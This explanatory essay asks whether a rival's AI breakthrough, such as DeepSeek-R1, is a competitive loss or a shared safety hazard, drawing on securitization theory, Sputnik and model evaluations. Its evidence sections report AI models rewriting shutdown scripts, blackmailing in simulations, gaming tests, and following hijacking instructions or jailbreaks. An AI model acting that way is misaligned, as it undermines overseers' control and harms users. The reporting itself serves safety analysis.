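# Treating a foreign AI breakthrough as a shared safety hazard rather than a competitive defeat

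## Two ways to read a rival's AI breakthrough

A foreign AI breakthrough is a sudden advance in artificial intelligence that a rival country makes sooner than its competitors expected. Governments have two main ways of presenting it. In the competitive framing, the advance is a loss of relative power that the country must make up for by spending more, moving faster or holding the rival back. In the shared-hazard framing, it is a source of accidents and misuse that endanger people in both countries, so the two governments need to work together even if they don't trust each other. The policies that usually go with the shared-hazard framing are joint testing of AI systems, emergency lines between capitals, and controls that keep dangerous capabilities from spreading to more states or to criminals and terrorists. In practice, the two countries are the United States and China.

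### Three kinds of breakthrough

The word "breakthrough" covers events that have little in common. A company may build a model that does things no earlier system could. Such a model is a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable in existence at a given time. Or a company may find a cheaper route to a capability that others already have, so that many more people can afford it. Or someone may use an AI system, perhaps an ordinary one, to make a dangerous discovery, such as a way into software that thousands of banks run or a design for a more contagious virus.

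The danger differs between the two cases. With a more capable model, the worry begins inside the company that built it, with misalignment, which is an AI system's pursuit of aims that its developers and users did not intend. With a cheaper route, the main worry is misuse, the deliberate use of an AI system by people to cause harm. Those people may work for a state, as in a military hacking unit, or for no state, as in a ransomware gang. Falling costs matter more for the gang, since the military unit could probably pay the old price. A dangerous discovery is information, so it can leak. Chinese and American banks run much of the same software and both populations catch the same viruses, so this kind of breakthrough fits the shared-hazard framing most easily.

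Much also depends on how the company releases its model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), distinguishes closed-weight models, which people can use only through an interface the developer controls, from open-weight models. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers a model acquires in training that determine what it does. Anyone can download an open model's weights, run the model on their own machines and alter it. The developer of a closed model can watch for abuse and cut off accounts, but an open model can't be recalled once it has been released.

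### DeepSeek-R1 and the first reactions to it

The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek, a Chinese company backed by the hedge fund High-Flyer, launched it on 20 January 2025, according to Bernama's *Trump Says Chinese AI App DeepSeek Should Be 'A Wakeup Call'* (2025). R1 is a reasoning model, which means it writes out a long series of intermediate steps before answering. This helps greatly with mathematics and programming. The capability was not new, since OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, had offered a reasoning model called o1 since September 2024.

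*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the R1 model was built. The team started with an existing DeepSeek language model with 671 billion parameters and trained it by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for successful attempts. The model produced sixteen answers to each question, and a simple program scored them by comparing mathematical results with the known solution or running code against test cases. The training procedure then calculated how many standard deviations each score was from the average of the sixteen, and made the model more likely to produce the above-average answers. This didn't require people to write examples of good reasoning for the model to copy. An early version, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, passing the average human competitor. R1-Zero's answers were hard to read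 and mixed Chinese with English, so the team added further training for readability, helpfulness and harmlessness. The finished R1 scored 79.8%.

DeepSeek published R1's weights, the method, and several smaller models it had trained to imitate R1. Sinofsky and Casado (2025), in *DeepSeek*, listed what had caught people's attention: an MIT licence (which lets others reuse the model with hardly any conditions), performance close to the frontier, and an "alleged" cost of $5.6 million. This cost, though only alleged, shocked people most. DW's *DeepSeek's popularity should be a wake-up call, Trump says* (2025) said the chatbot's success seemed to have destroyed the belief that AI development takes many billions of dollars. Zakaria, in *DeepSeek has created a 21st-century Sputnik moment*, added that Americans had counted on their advantages in funding, advanced chips and innovation to keep them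 well ahead. R1 was mainly a cheaper way to achieve a known capability, and it undermined a theory about what protected the American lead.

On Monday 27 January, US stocks lost more than $1 trillion in value. Meyer (2025) judged that neither the Trump administration nor investors had seen it coming. Days earlier the president had announced a privately funded $500 billion programme of AI infrastructure, whose logic depended on scale. Trump called DeepSeek's rise a "wake-up call" and told American industry to be "laser-focused on competing to win". Nolan (2025), in *Trump calls DeepSeek a ‘wake-up call’ for U.S. tech*, reported that he also said a faster and cheaper way of making AI could be good for the United States. Hetzner (2025), in *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’*, reported that the venture capitalist called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", a reference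 to the Soviet satellite of 1957. Malik (2025), in *DeepSeek and the Not-So-Sputnik Moment*, rejected the comparison and thought it more informative about American neuroses than about DeepSeek.

Within the week, on 30 January, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House committee on competition with China asked the national security adviser to consider export controls on the chips that DeepSeek relied on, and to tighten checks on shipments through third countries. The risks mentioned in their statement, House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Call For Tightening Export Controls on Chips* (2025), are to Americans' data and security.

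Some of the evidence for treating R1 as a shared safety hazard came from DeepSeek itself. In a revised version of their paper, Guo and colleagues warn that users can trick R1 into giving dangerous instructions, such as how to make explosives, and that better reasoning makes such plans more workable. They add that anyone can retrain a public model in ways that weaken its safeguards. They rate R1's built-in safety as moderate, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and say that a separate "risk control system" raises it, but a person who runs a downloaded copy can leave that system out. These risks apply in China as much as in the United States. They do not make R1 a grave danger, and a model about as safe as one that millions of people already used was a weak reason for emergency diplomacy. American government testers have since examined DeepSeek's models more closely.

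### The distance between the two countries in late 2026

Chinese models now trail the best American ones by about half a year. The American government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in the spring. CAISI (2026) also found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, had overall abilities similar to those of an American model from six months earlier, and hacking abilities similar to those of one from four months earlier. On hacking, UK AISI puts the lag of leading open models at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. The state newspaper China Daily, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), reports a performance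 gap of around 3 percent. There is no fixed rate for converting that gap into months, so it does not necessarily mean a shorter lag.

The gap may widen again. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) describes delays at two Chinese companies. One cause is that OpenAI and its American competitor Anthropic have become better at preventing distillation, the training of one model on a stronger model's answers. Another is an American rule, in force since 19 November, that restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centres abroad. Z.ai has missed the planned date for its next flagship model, and Moonshot AI expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

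On these figures, the most likely Chinese surprise in the near future is another cheap or open version of something American companies could do some months earlier. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, shook financial markets much as R1 had, DW reported. Yet the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), based on joint testing by the British and American institutes, found it well short of the latest frontier models at hacking. A fall in share prices is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. CAISI's comparison over time also has a limit, because it covers publicly released models, and a company could have a breakthrough for months before anyone outside tests it.

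### How an advance becomes a threat

R1 became a matter of national security within ten days. A theory from international relations may help explain why, and why it became that particular kind of security issue. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set it out in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998) and called the process securitization. They argue that an issue becomes a security issue when somebody successfully presents it as one. They treat the declaration as a speech act, an act performed by speaking. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* quotes their comparisons with placing a bet, making a promise and naming a ship.

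Securitization begins when someone with standing, usually a political leader or an official, declares that a threat exists. The declaration names something that must survive, called the referent object, which LibreTexts' *The Basics of Securitisation Theory* describes as the thing under threat and in need of protection. Until an audience, such as a legislature or the voting public, accepts the claim, the declaration is only an attempt, or "securitizing move". If the audience accepts it, measures that would have looked excessive in ordinary politics, such as secrecy, emergency spending and bans, become legitimate.

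The theory does not cover whether the threat is real, so it is useful for comparing two framings of one event but not for choosing between them. That choice requires evidence about the AI systems.

In a November joint report on Chinese AI models by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and its partners, the committee chairmen declare the models a threat to American networks, products, critical infrastructure and public services. They compare the models with Huawei and ZTE telecommunications equipment, which spread because it was cheap and worked well, and then cost billions of dollars to remove. Their main audience is Congress, which would have to pay. The measures they want follow closely from what they aim to protect: an American open-weight alternative, a record of where Chinese models are running, better sharing of threat information, penalties for illicit extraction of American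 capabilities, and common rules with allies.

The committee found that Chinese models may differ in behaviour and security in ways that ordinary evaluations do not detect. If so, the concern extends beyond American infrastructure to people in both countries, because Chinese companies and public bodies run these models too and a hidden fault would also hurt them. Removing the models from American networks would not help people in China. Nor would it fully protect Americans, because a criminal group anywhere could still download a copy. If the aim is to protect everyone the fault could harm, it makes sense to tell the developer about it, work out with Chinese experts what the ordinary tests missed, and have a way to warn the other government quickly when something goes wrong. Both governments have reason to take some measures under either framing, such as keeping a model that helps with biological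 weapons away from terrorists.

Changing the referent object also changes who must make the declaration and who must accept it, which puts the shared-hazard framing at a disadvantage. An American president can speak for the American nation, but no officeholder can speak for people in both countries. Two leaders therefore have to make the declaration, or at least not contradict each other, and two audiences have to accept it. Each audience will suspect that the other side is using talk of danger to gain time.

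Identifying who is at risk does not by itself determine which measures to take. An official who believed that Chinese developers were unusually careless could defend chip controls as a way to protect people everywhere, including in China. A risk to people in both countries supports working with Beijing only if the danger does not depend much on which country builds the system.

A government can also decline to treat a rival's breakthrough as a security issue. Trump's remark that cheaper AI might be good for America is an example. On this view, a foreign company finds a better method and American companies learn from it, as happens with cars and televisions. Theorists call it desecuritization when an issue returns from emergency politics to normal bargaining. The shared-hazard framing still treats the breakthrough as dangerous, though its less hostile tone can make it look like desecuritization.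 It also requires exceptional measures, including that each government tell a military rival about weaknesses in its most advanced technology.

*Macrosecuritization and Security Constellations* (Buzan and Wæver, 2009) extends securitization theory to a larger scale. Buzan and Wæver's earlier work had concentrated on what they call the middle level of world politics, where states and similar groups construct each other as friends or enemies. Such groups can easily present one another as threats, but a speaker who names a danger to the whole international system struggles to find an audience. Macrosecuritization is the process of securitizing at that larger scale, and in the fullest case the thing to be protected is humanity. Rivals can still make such claims against each other, as the Cold War blocs did when each claimed to be defending a way of life for all mankind. The shared-hazard framing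 needs a narrower claim about humanity, in which the rival's population is among those to be protected and the rival's government is not the threat. Both governments have voiced concern about AI's risks even as the gap between them closes, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). Those statements fall short of a common declaration, and so far no macrosecuritization of AI has taken hold.

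### Sputnik, and doing both at once

Those who call an AI model a Sputnik moment usually mean that the country should now race. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1 on 4 October 1957. *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People* (Rampell, 2025) tells the familiar story of how a 184-pound satellite that did little except beep prompted an expensive American crash programme, which put astronauts on the moon by 1969. The story is accurate but incomplete. In 1958 the United States sped up its missile programmes, founded the research agency now known as DARPA, created NASA, and passed the National Defense Education Act, which provided federal money for teaching science, mathematics and foreign languages.

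The same administration was also negotiating with Moscow that year. In January 1958 President Eisenhower wrote to the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, proposing that both countries use outer space only for peaceful purposes. That summer scientists from the two blocs met in Geneva to work out how each side could detect the other's nuclear tests. At the end of October the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened talks there on a test ban. All three soon stopped testing, and the pause lasted until the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961. In 1963 the three governments signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

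Disarmament negotiations were already under way before Sputnik's launch, and public fear of radioactive fallout did more to advance them. The episode still supports the claim that a government can respond to a rival's advance as a competitor and also bargain with that rival over a danger to both. The two efforts mostly did not interfere with each other. Training more physics teachers, for example, did not hinder the negotiators in Geneva. The exception was nuclear testing. A ban limited what American weapons laboratories could develop, so Edward Teller and other weapons scientists opposed it. The conflict is probably greater with AI, because the tests that show whether a model is dangerous also show what it can do, and a government that wants to stay ahead may not want to reveal either.

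R1 also differed from Sputnik in a way that supports the shared-hazard reading. Anyone with enough computers could run R1 on the day it came out, including people neither government would want to have it, whereas few people who heard Sputnik's signal in 1957 could have built a satellite. As Zakaria points out, R1 also came from a private company and Sputnik from a state space programme, so an understanding between governments would have to bind companies as well.

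### What the framing leaves open

The shared-hazard framing is compatible with rivalry between the two countries. An American official can believe that a Chinese model puts both populations at risk and also want American companies to stay ahead, sell more and supply better military systems. Eisenhower's officials wanted both a nuclear test ban and missiles. The framing applies to particular dangers, so a government can adopt it for an AI system that helps amateurs make pathogens without adopting it for market share or the military balance around Taiwan.

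It also differs from a general halt to AI development. Under a halt, each side gives up capabilities it could have had and has to be sure that the other has done the same. Joint testing, emergency lines and limits on the spread of dangerous capabilities are meant for a situation in which companies on both sides keep building AI. A government could want both a halt and these measures, but the case for one does not depend on the other.

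Some people who fear AI still treat China as an adversary to hold back. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) want American companies to slow down so that safety and security work can catch up, even if no deal with Beijing is possible. They argue that this plan depends on how large China's gap with the United States would be if American companies slowed. They therefore separate what Chinese developers can do with their own chips, talent and data from what those developers get from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation. They single out distillation because it may contribute a great deal and looks comparatively easy to stop.

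## Whether the danger depends on who builds the system

The case for treating a rival's breakthrough as a shared hazard has three premises: the breakthrough raises the risk of serious harm, the harm would cross borders, and the risk does not depend on the developer's nationality. If all three are true, rivals have a common interest in reducing the risk.

The claim that the danger doesn't depend on who builds the system has a strong version, that the risk is equal whichever country builds it, and a weak version, that people in both countries face some risk either way. If one family in a semi-detached house is careless with its stove, a fire is more likely to start on that side, but a fire on either side can burn down both homes. Likewise, evidence that Chinese developers take less care than American ones would refute the strong version but not the weak one.

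### Added risk and shared harm

How much danger a breakthrough adds depends on what people could already do. In their joint test of Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI had the model attempt a 32-step attack on an undefended, simulated corporate network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In another test, on 41 flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, K3 never managed to run programs of its choice on the target. The best models did so 20 times on average.

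So K3 brought no new hacking ability into the world, but it may still have raised the risk. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public gets those models with the safeguards on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. K3 also got further than GLM-5.2, which had been the best open-weight model at hacking and averaged step 11. A criminal could therefore have gained from K3 even though stronger models existed. *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which DeepSeek commissioned from the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI, also says that lower capability does not necessarily mean lower risk in use. The model it assesses has dangerous capabilities below the frontier.

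A model built in one country can cause harm in another. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint paper by Concordia AI and Z.ai, that other companies build many of their applications on a few open models. One hidden flaw can therefore cause failures in many places at once. The owner of a closed model can repair it for everyone, but a flaw in an open model persists wherever a developer doesn't install the update.

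Other harms are confined to one country. If a Chinese hospital relies on a model that gives bad medical advice, its own patients suffer and foreign governments have little at stake. Even a harm that crosses a border creates a common interest only if both countries stand to lose from it. If the Chinese government ordered a cyberattack on the American electricity grid, it would expect to gain from the attack.

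### Misalignment, criminals and states

Misalignment could harm both China and the United States. A misaligned system has aims its developers did not intend, so their national loyalties would not protect anyone. If a Chinese company lost control of a system that could copy itself and break into networks, Chinese networks would be among the first at risk. Neither government would gain from such an accident in its own country.

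Misuse by non-state actors also fits the argument fairly well. A ransomware gang cares more about a model's abilities, its price and how readily it refuses requests than about the nationality of the company that trained it. Both governments usually want to keep such groups from getting dangerous help. However, a government that tolerates hackers on its territory because they attack only foreigners does not share its rival's interest in stopping them. This exception matters less for biological weapons, because an epidemic spreads to people the attacker did not choose.

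The argument fails when the rival state deliberately uses AI against others. ARI's *AI safety research highlights of 2025* (2025) mentions the interception of the first reported AI-orchestrated espionage campaign, which was allegedly state-backed. Espionage benefits the spying government at the victim's expense, so that government has no wish to make its tools less effective. Rival states do sometimes agree to limit weapons, but they do it because each fears what the other would do on purpose. The case for such arms control has to include some way to deal with deliberate cheating.

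One model can pose all of these dangers, since a gang and a military unit can both download it. An official who asks whether R1 was a hazard or a threat needs a separate answer for each danger.

### Three thought experiments

Suppose a British company, rather than a Chinese one, had released R1 with the same weights. Criminals could have downloaded it just as easily and used the same tricks to get the same dangerous answers. Americans would have had much less reason to fear that the company's government would use the next version against them. Replacing a rival with an ally removes most of the danger from deliberate state use but doesn't change the danger from misalignment or criminal misuse. An official who was alarmed by R1 only because it was Chinese was therefore not worried about those two hazards.

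Washington would probably learn of a flaw in a British model sooner than it would learn of the same flaw in an identical Chinese model, and have more influence over its repair. Part of the danger from the Chinese model therefore comes from poor relations between Washington and Beijing. Better communication could reduce that part without any change in the technology.

Suppose the Chinese armed forces had a perfectly aligned model, one that always did what its developers and users intended. It would not escape their control, but it might be more dangerous to the United States than a flawed model, because a hacking system that reliably follows orders is a better weapon. A technique that makes AI more controllable reduces the risk of an accident for both countries, but it can also make a rival's military systems more dependable. An American official could therefore accept the argument that misalignment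 is a shared hazard and still hesitate to share such a technique.

In the remaining case, an American company builds the most capable model in the world, and it is misaligned. Americans are then in more danger than before, even though the United States has won under the competitive framing. They may also be in more danger than the Chinese, because American companies and public agencies would probably adopt the model first. Beijing would have good reason to want a warning. This case deserves more attention than it gets in arguments about Chinese AI. American companies are ahead, so if greater capability brings new kinds of misalignment, they will probably appear in the United States first.

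### Misbehaviour in models from both countries

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025; reprinted in part in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, 2026), Anthropic tested its own models and those of OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers, 16 in all, in simulations where something stood between the model and its goal. Models that would normally refuse harmful requests sometimes blackmailed people or helped with corporate espionage when reaching the goal required it. Anthropic knew of no such case in real use. The study is good evidence that the problem does not come from one company's way of training, though we can learn little from artificial scenarios about how often it would occur in ordinary work.

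Concordia AI has found related behaviour in a Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813. The model rewrote the scripts for shutting it down in 40% of the relevant cases when it ran without guardrails, the additional protections that a company can put around a model, and in 12% when it ran with them. It also often showed signs of recognising that it was in a test, both here and on a benchmark named after Anthropic's study. Concordia AI therefore advises caution about the results, which may overstate or understate what the model would do in use.

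Models from both countries also take shortcuts. NIST, the American standards institute that houses CAISI, reviewed records of models attempting 40 hacking puzzles. It identified three cases of OpenAI's GPT-5 finding a solution online, one of OpenAI's o3 doing so, and none among the models from Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Concordia AI later found that DeepSeek V4 Pro tended to search directly for answers or exploit weaknesses in the test environment. These faults are minor, but they have the same form as serious misalignment, in that the system gets the score without doing what the tester wanted.

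Models from the same country, and even the same company, can differ widely. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) scores 13 frontier models partly on "misaligned motive", which includes self-preservation, power-seeking and sycophancy. Among Alibaba's Qwen models, the versions that reason before answering scored 18% to 33% higher on this measure than the versions that don't.

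*Not a Monolith* (2026) compares Chinese and Western models more directly, testing whether interacting AI agents settle into cooperative, neutral or aggressive behaviour. Cooperation was the most common result in six of twelve combinations of Chinese developer and prompt, and in nine of twelve for Western developers. If there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five (p = 0.21), so the result does not establish a national difference, but there were too few combinations to rule one out. The evidence was stronger that Chinese developers' models differed from one another.

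These studies support the weak claim, because developers in both countries have built models that misbehave. They do not prove the strong claim, because that would require comparable models from many companies in each country, at similar levels of capability and with the same settings. Scientists in both countries also regard control as a shared research problem. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists the ability to interrupt an AI system among its principles, and its steering committee includes Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University in Beijing.

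### Hijacking and jailbreaks

The measured differences are larger for misuse. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports a September 2025 comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Some tests covered agent hijacking, which NIST defines as hiding malicious instructions in material an AI agent reads, such as an email or a website. Agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow such instructions. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

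CAISI also tested jailbreaks, in which the user tricks a model into answering a request it should refuse. With a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. This is strong evidence that risk differed between developers, at least for these models in 2025.

But safety also varied among companies from the same country. The China Media Project found in DeepSeek's technical papers that DeepSeek's model was jailbroken up to three times as often as comparable models from Alibaba, which is also Chinese, or from the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* summarises Concordia AI's tests of models from 15 developers in 2025. In those tests, only OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models consistently scored above 80 for resistance to 31 jailbreaking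 methods. The risk of loss of control rose sharply for Grok models, from the American company xAI, and biological risk rose steeply for Hunyuan models, from the Chinese company Tencent.

Concordia AI later found DeepSeek's V4 Pro 0813 substantially safer than the April version, and with guardrails it did as well as or better than comparable open-weight models. But when attackers adapted their jailbreaks to the model's responses, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18 to 47 points.

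### What a rival's test can show

CAISI belongs to a government that is competing with China, and President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to assess "adversary" systems. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, greeted the DeepSeek results by saying that American AI dominates and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. An interest like this can influence which models a tester chooses, which comparisons it makes and which results it puts first. It has less effect on whether R1-0528 answers a particular malicious request, because anyone with enough computing power, including Chinese researchers who distrust CAISI, can download the model and repeat the test.

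TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* notes that CAISI ran the weights locally rather than through the companies' own services. For DeepSeek, this is a fair test of what a criminal could get from a download, but it is less informative about the company's ordinary customers, who also get the "risk control system". That system may not help much, since the China Media Project reports jailbreaking the model on DeepSeek's website in five minutes. One of the American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss, was also open-weight. TechRepublic reports that American models complied with 5% to 12% of harmful requests. If that range includes gpt-oss, open release alone cannot explain why DeepSeek's models did so badly.

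A finding is more convincing when testers with the opposite interest reach it too. DeepSeek itself published the unfavourable jailbreaking figures. Concordia AI found serious weaknesses in DeepSeek's models in a study that DeepSeek paid for, under terms that gave the company no power to change the findings. Concordia AI has its own interests, since it wrote the open-weight framework with Z.ai, whose GLM 5.3 was one of the models it compared with DeepSeek's. But a paid Chinese tester and an American government agency both found that DeepSeek's models give way too easily to jailbreaks, and neither national bias nor the choice of settings is likely to explain both results.

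The two sides' testers also look for different things. CAISI counted how often models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives, and DeepSeek's did so four times as often as the American ones. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, the Chinese research institute CAICT and the company Ant Group found that 6% of R1's reasoning involved sensitive categories, which they called a new type of content security risk. Neither result has much to do with accidents that could hurt both countries. On jailbreaking, though, both sides seem to want the same thing from a model.

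### Safeguards at the companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* is the most detailed comparison of companies' practices. A panel of seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June. Scores follow the American university scale, where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

| Company | Country | Overall grade | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ | 2.66 |
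| OpenAI | United States | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | United States | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | United States | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | China | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | United States | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | China | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | France | F | 0.33 |

The five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind account for most of the gap. Meta and xAI average 0.99, and xAI scores below two of the three Chinese companies. The best grade for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping very advanced AI under control, was a D+. All three Chinese companies failed that category, as did Meta, xAI and Mistral.

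The index rewards openness, which may put Chinese companies at a disadvantage. Z.ai was the only Chinese company to answer the survey, and the indicators include European and G7 codes that a Chinese company has less reason to adopt. A company that tests carefully but publishes little gets a low score. That is reasonable for deciding whom outsiders can trust, but it makes the index a poor measure of how often a model will cause harm.

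Since June the Chinese companies have published more about safety. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites a count of 857 model releases since 2021, of which only 3.6% came with a safety report from the developer. Tencent has now issued an 81-page document on its Hy4 model that includes outside tests of frontier risks. Z.ai reviewed the security of GLM 5.3 and released its weights in stages. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that Moonshot reduced the offensive hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the weights. Meanwhile, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that the leading American companies Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits.

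China also has its own framework for judging these risks. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI define "red lines", which are unacceptable outcomes, and "yellow lines", which are early signs that a developer needs stronger precautions. The lines cover hacking, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), the laboratory tests models for dangers including strategic deception and self-replication. Anthropic or OpenAI would recognise most of this list. However, a laboratory's framework does not bind companies, and the Future of Life Institute found that Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek had each published no safety framework.

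### Nationality, company or open release

Censorship is the trait most clearly tied to a developer's nationality. NIST reports that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was highly censored in Chinese, at a rate similar to that of DeepSeek's R1-0528. The two companies are competitors, but both have to obey Chinese content rules.

Nationality can affect safety in less direct ways. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of a Chinese AI conference, says that the leading Chinese developers generally treat safety as a matter of compliance and that regulators focus more on content than on catastrophic misuse. If so, Chinese companies have less incentive to test for dangers the rules don't cover. Several people at the conference also argued that American limits on computing power leave Chinese developers with less of it for safety testing. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but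 the argument is plausible because testing uses the same scarce chips as training. If they are right, American policy causes some of the national difference.

Resistance to jailbreaks seems to depend more on the company than on the country. Alibaba did better than DeepSeek under the same government, and resistance also varies among the American companies, with Anthropic and xAI at opposite ends.

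In Concordia AI's 2025 tests, open and closed models were broadly similar in capability and safety, so publishing a model's weights does not seem to go with worse behaviour. But the developer can no longer control a model once its weights are public, so Tse and colleagues want developers to set lower limits on dangerous capability for open models. They add that retraining a model, even on harmless data, can accidentally weaken its safeguards. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, while the leading American companies mostly do not, so a difference in release policy can be mistaken for a difference between nations.

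Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. Concordia AI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 cast some doubt on that choice. If guardrails cut interference with shutdown from 40% to 12%, a downloaded copy without them is more likely to resist its operator. The size of the effect is uncertain because the model was aware of being tested, but the possibility deserves study before anyone treats open release as only a misuse problem. Guardrails against misuse have also received more attention. Wagner and Lindblad, in *AI Safety in China*, report Concordia AI's finding that in early 2026 safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated.

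### Which version of the claim the policies need

An emergency line is useful even if one country's systems are more dangerous than the other's. If an American official believes that Chinese models are ten times as likely as American ones to cause a serious accident, that official has more reason to want a quick warning from Beijing, and Beijing still has some reason to want one from Washington. Joint testing can also help when the risks are unequal. If Chinese models are easier to jailbreak, Americans become safer when Chinese developers learn how to prevent jailbreaks.

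Limits on the spread of dangerous capabilities depend more on how unequal the risks are. If the two countries' companies released similar models with similar safeguards, one rule could require about the same of both. A rule on open weights would now burden Chinese companies more, and Beijing would probably expect something in return.

The strong claim matters most for the safety case for chip controls, which depends on Chinese developers being far more careless than American ones and likely to remain so. The evidence on jailbreaks provides some support for this case, especially for open models that can do more than any other model a criminal could obtain. But the differences between developers change quickly. DeepSeek improved within four months, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh place in a single edition of the Future of Life Institute's index. Chip controls are poorly suited to such faults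 because they take years to work and slow a whole country's industry, while a particular company might fix its faults in its next model. They also do nothing about a misaligned model built in the United States.

Even the weak claim is of little help when the rival state uses the system deliberately, because that state expects the other side to bear most of the harm. A government whose networks are under attack from a Chinese AI system may not know at first whether Beijing ordered the attack, a criminal started it or the system is out of control. It would need to find out before deciding how to respond.

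## The security dilemma and the case for acceleration

A government usually has to respond to a rival's AI breakthrough before it knows what the rival intends to do with it. That uncertainty can push two countries into a race that neither wants, even if both know it is dangerous. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe, so the other responds in kind. The dilemma makes restraint difficult after a foreign breakthrough, because a country that slows down alone may end up weaker without being much safer.

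### How precautions become threats

The political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" in 1950 to describe what happens among groups with no authority above them. Even when no group is greedy or aggressive, each fears that another will attack or dominate it, so it gathers power to protect itself. The others then feel less secure and prepare for the worst, which confirms the original fear.

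Robert Jervis developed the idea in his 1978 article "Cooperation under the Security Dilemma". *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, published online in 2011, credits him with explaining how states with compatible goals can still end up at war. Jervis thought the severity of the dilemma depended mostly on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether a state can tell its neighbour's offensive measures from its defensive ones. Telling them apart is harder with a tank division, which can repel an invasion or carry one out, than with a border fortress, which can't advance.

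| | Attack is easier | Defence is easier |
|---|---|---|
| **Measures look alike** | Very dangerous: waiting is risky and every build-up looks hostile | States still alarm each other, but can usually protect themselves |
| **Measures look different** | A state can see aggression coming, though it may struggle to stop it | Safest: states can defend themselves without frightening anyone |

Jervis also argued that two states cooperate more readily when being cheated would hurt them less, when a fight would hurt them both more, and when each expects the other to cooperate.

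Rosato (2026) gives conditions less weight, arguing in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma* that great powers are always in the dilemma and that it almost invariably makes them compete. If he is right, a technology that favours defence will do little to calm Washington and Beijing. They could still compete in general and bargain over a particular danger, as the nuclear powers did over atmospheric testing.

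### Attack and defence with AI

A model that finds software flaws helps both the owner who wants to fix them and the intruder who wants to exploit them. The defender gains if the owner has the model first and customers install the fix quickly. When a hospital or power company runs old software that nobody updates, the attacker gains. Biology probably favours the attacker more, since developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer than releasing a virus.

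Military uses could make waiting more directly dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) gives the example of an AI system that can locate another country's nuclear weapons. Its owner might be able to destroy them before the other country could retaliate. In a crisis, the threatened country might launch its weapons while it still had them.

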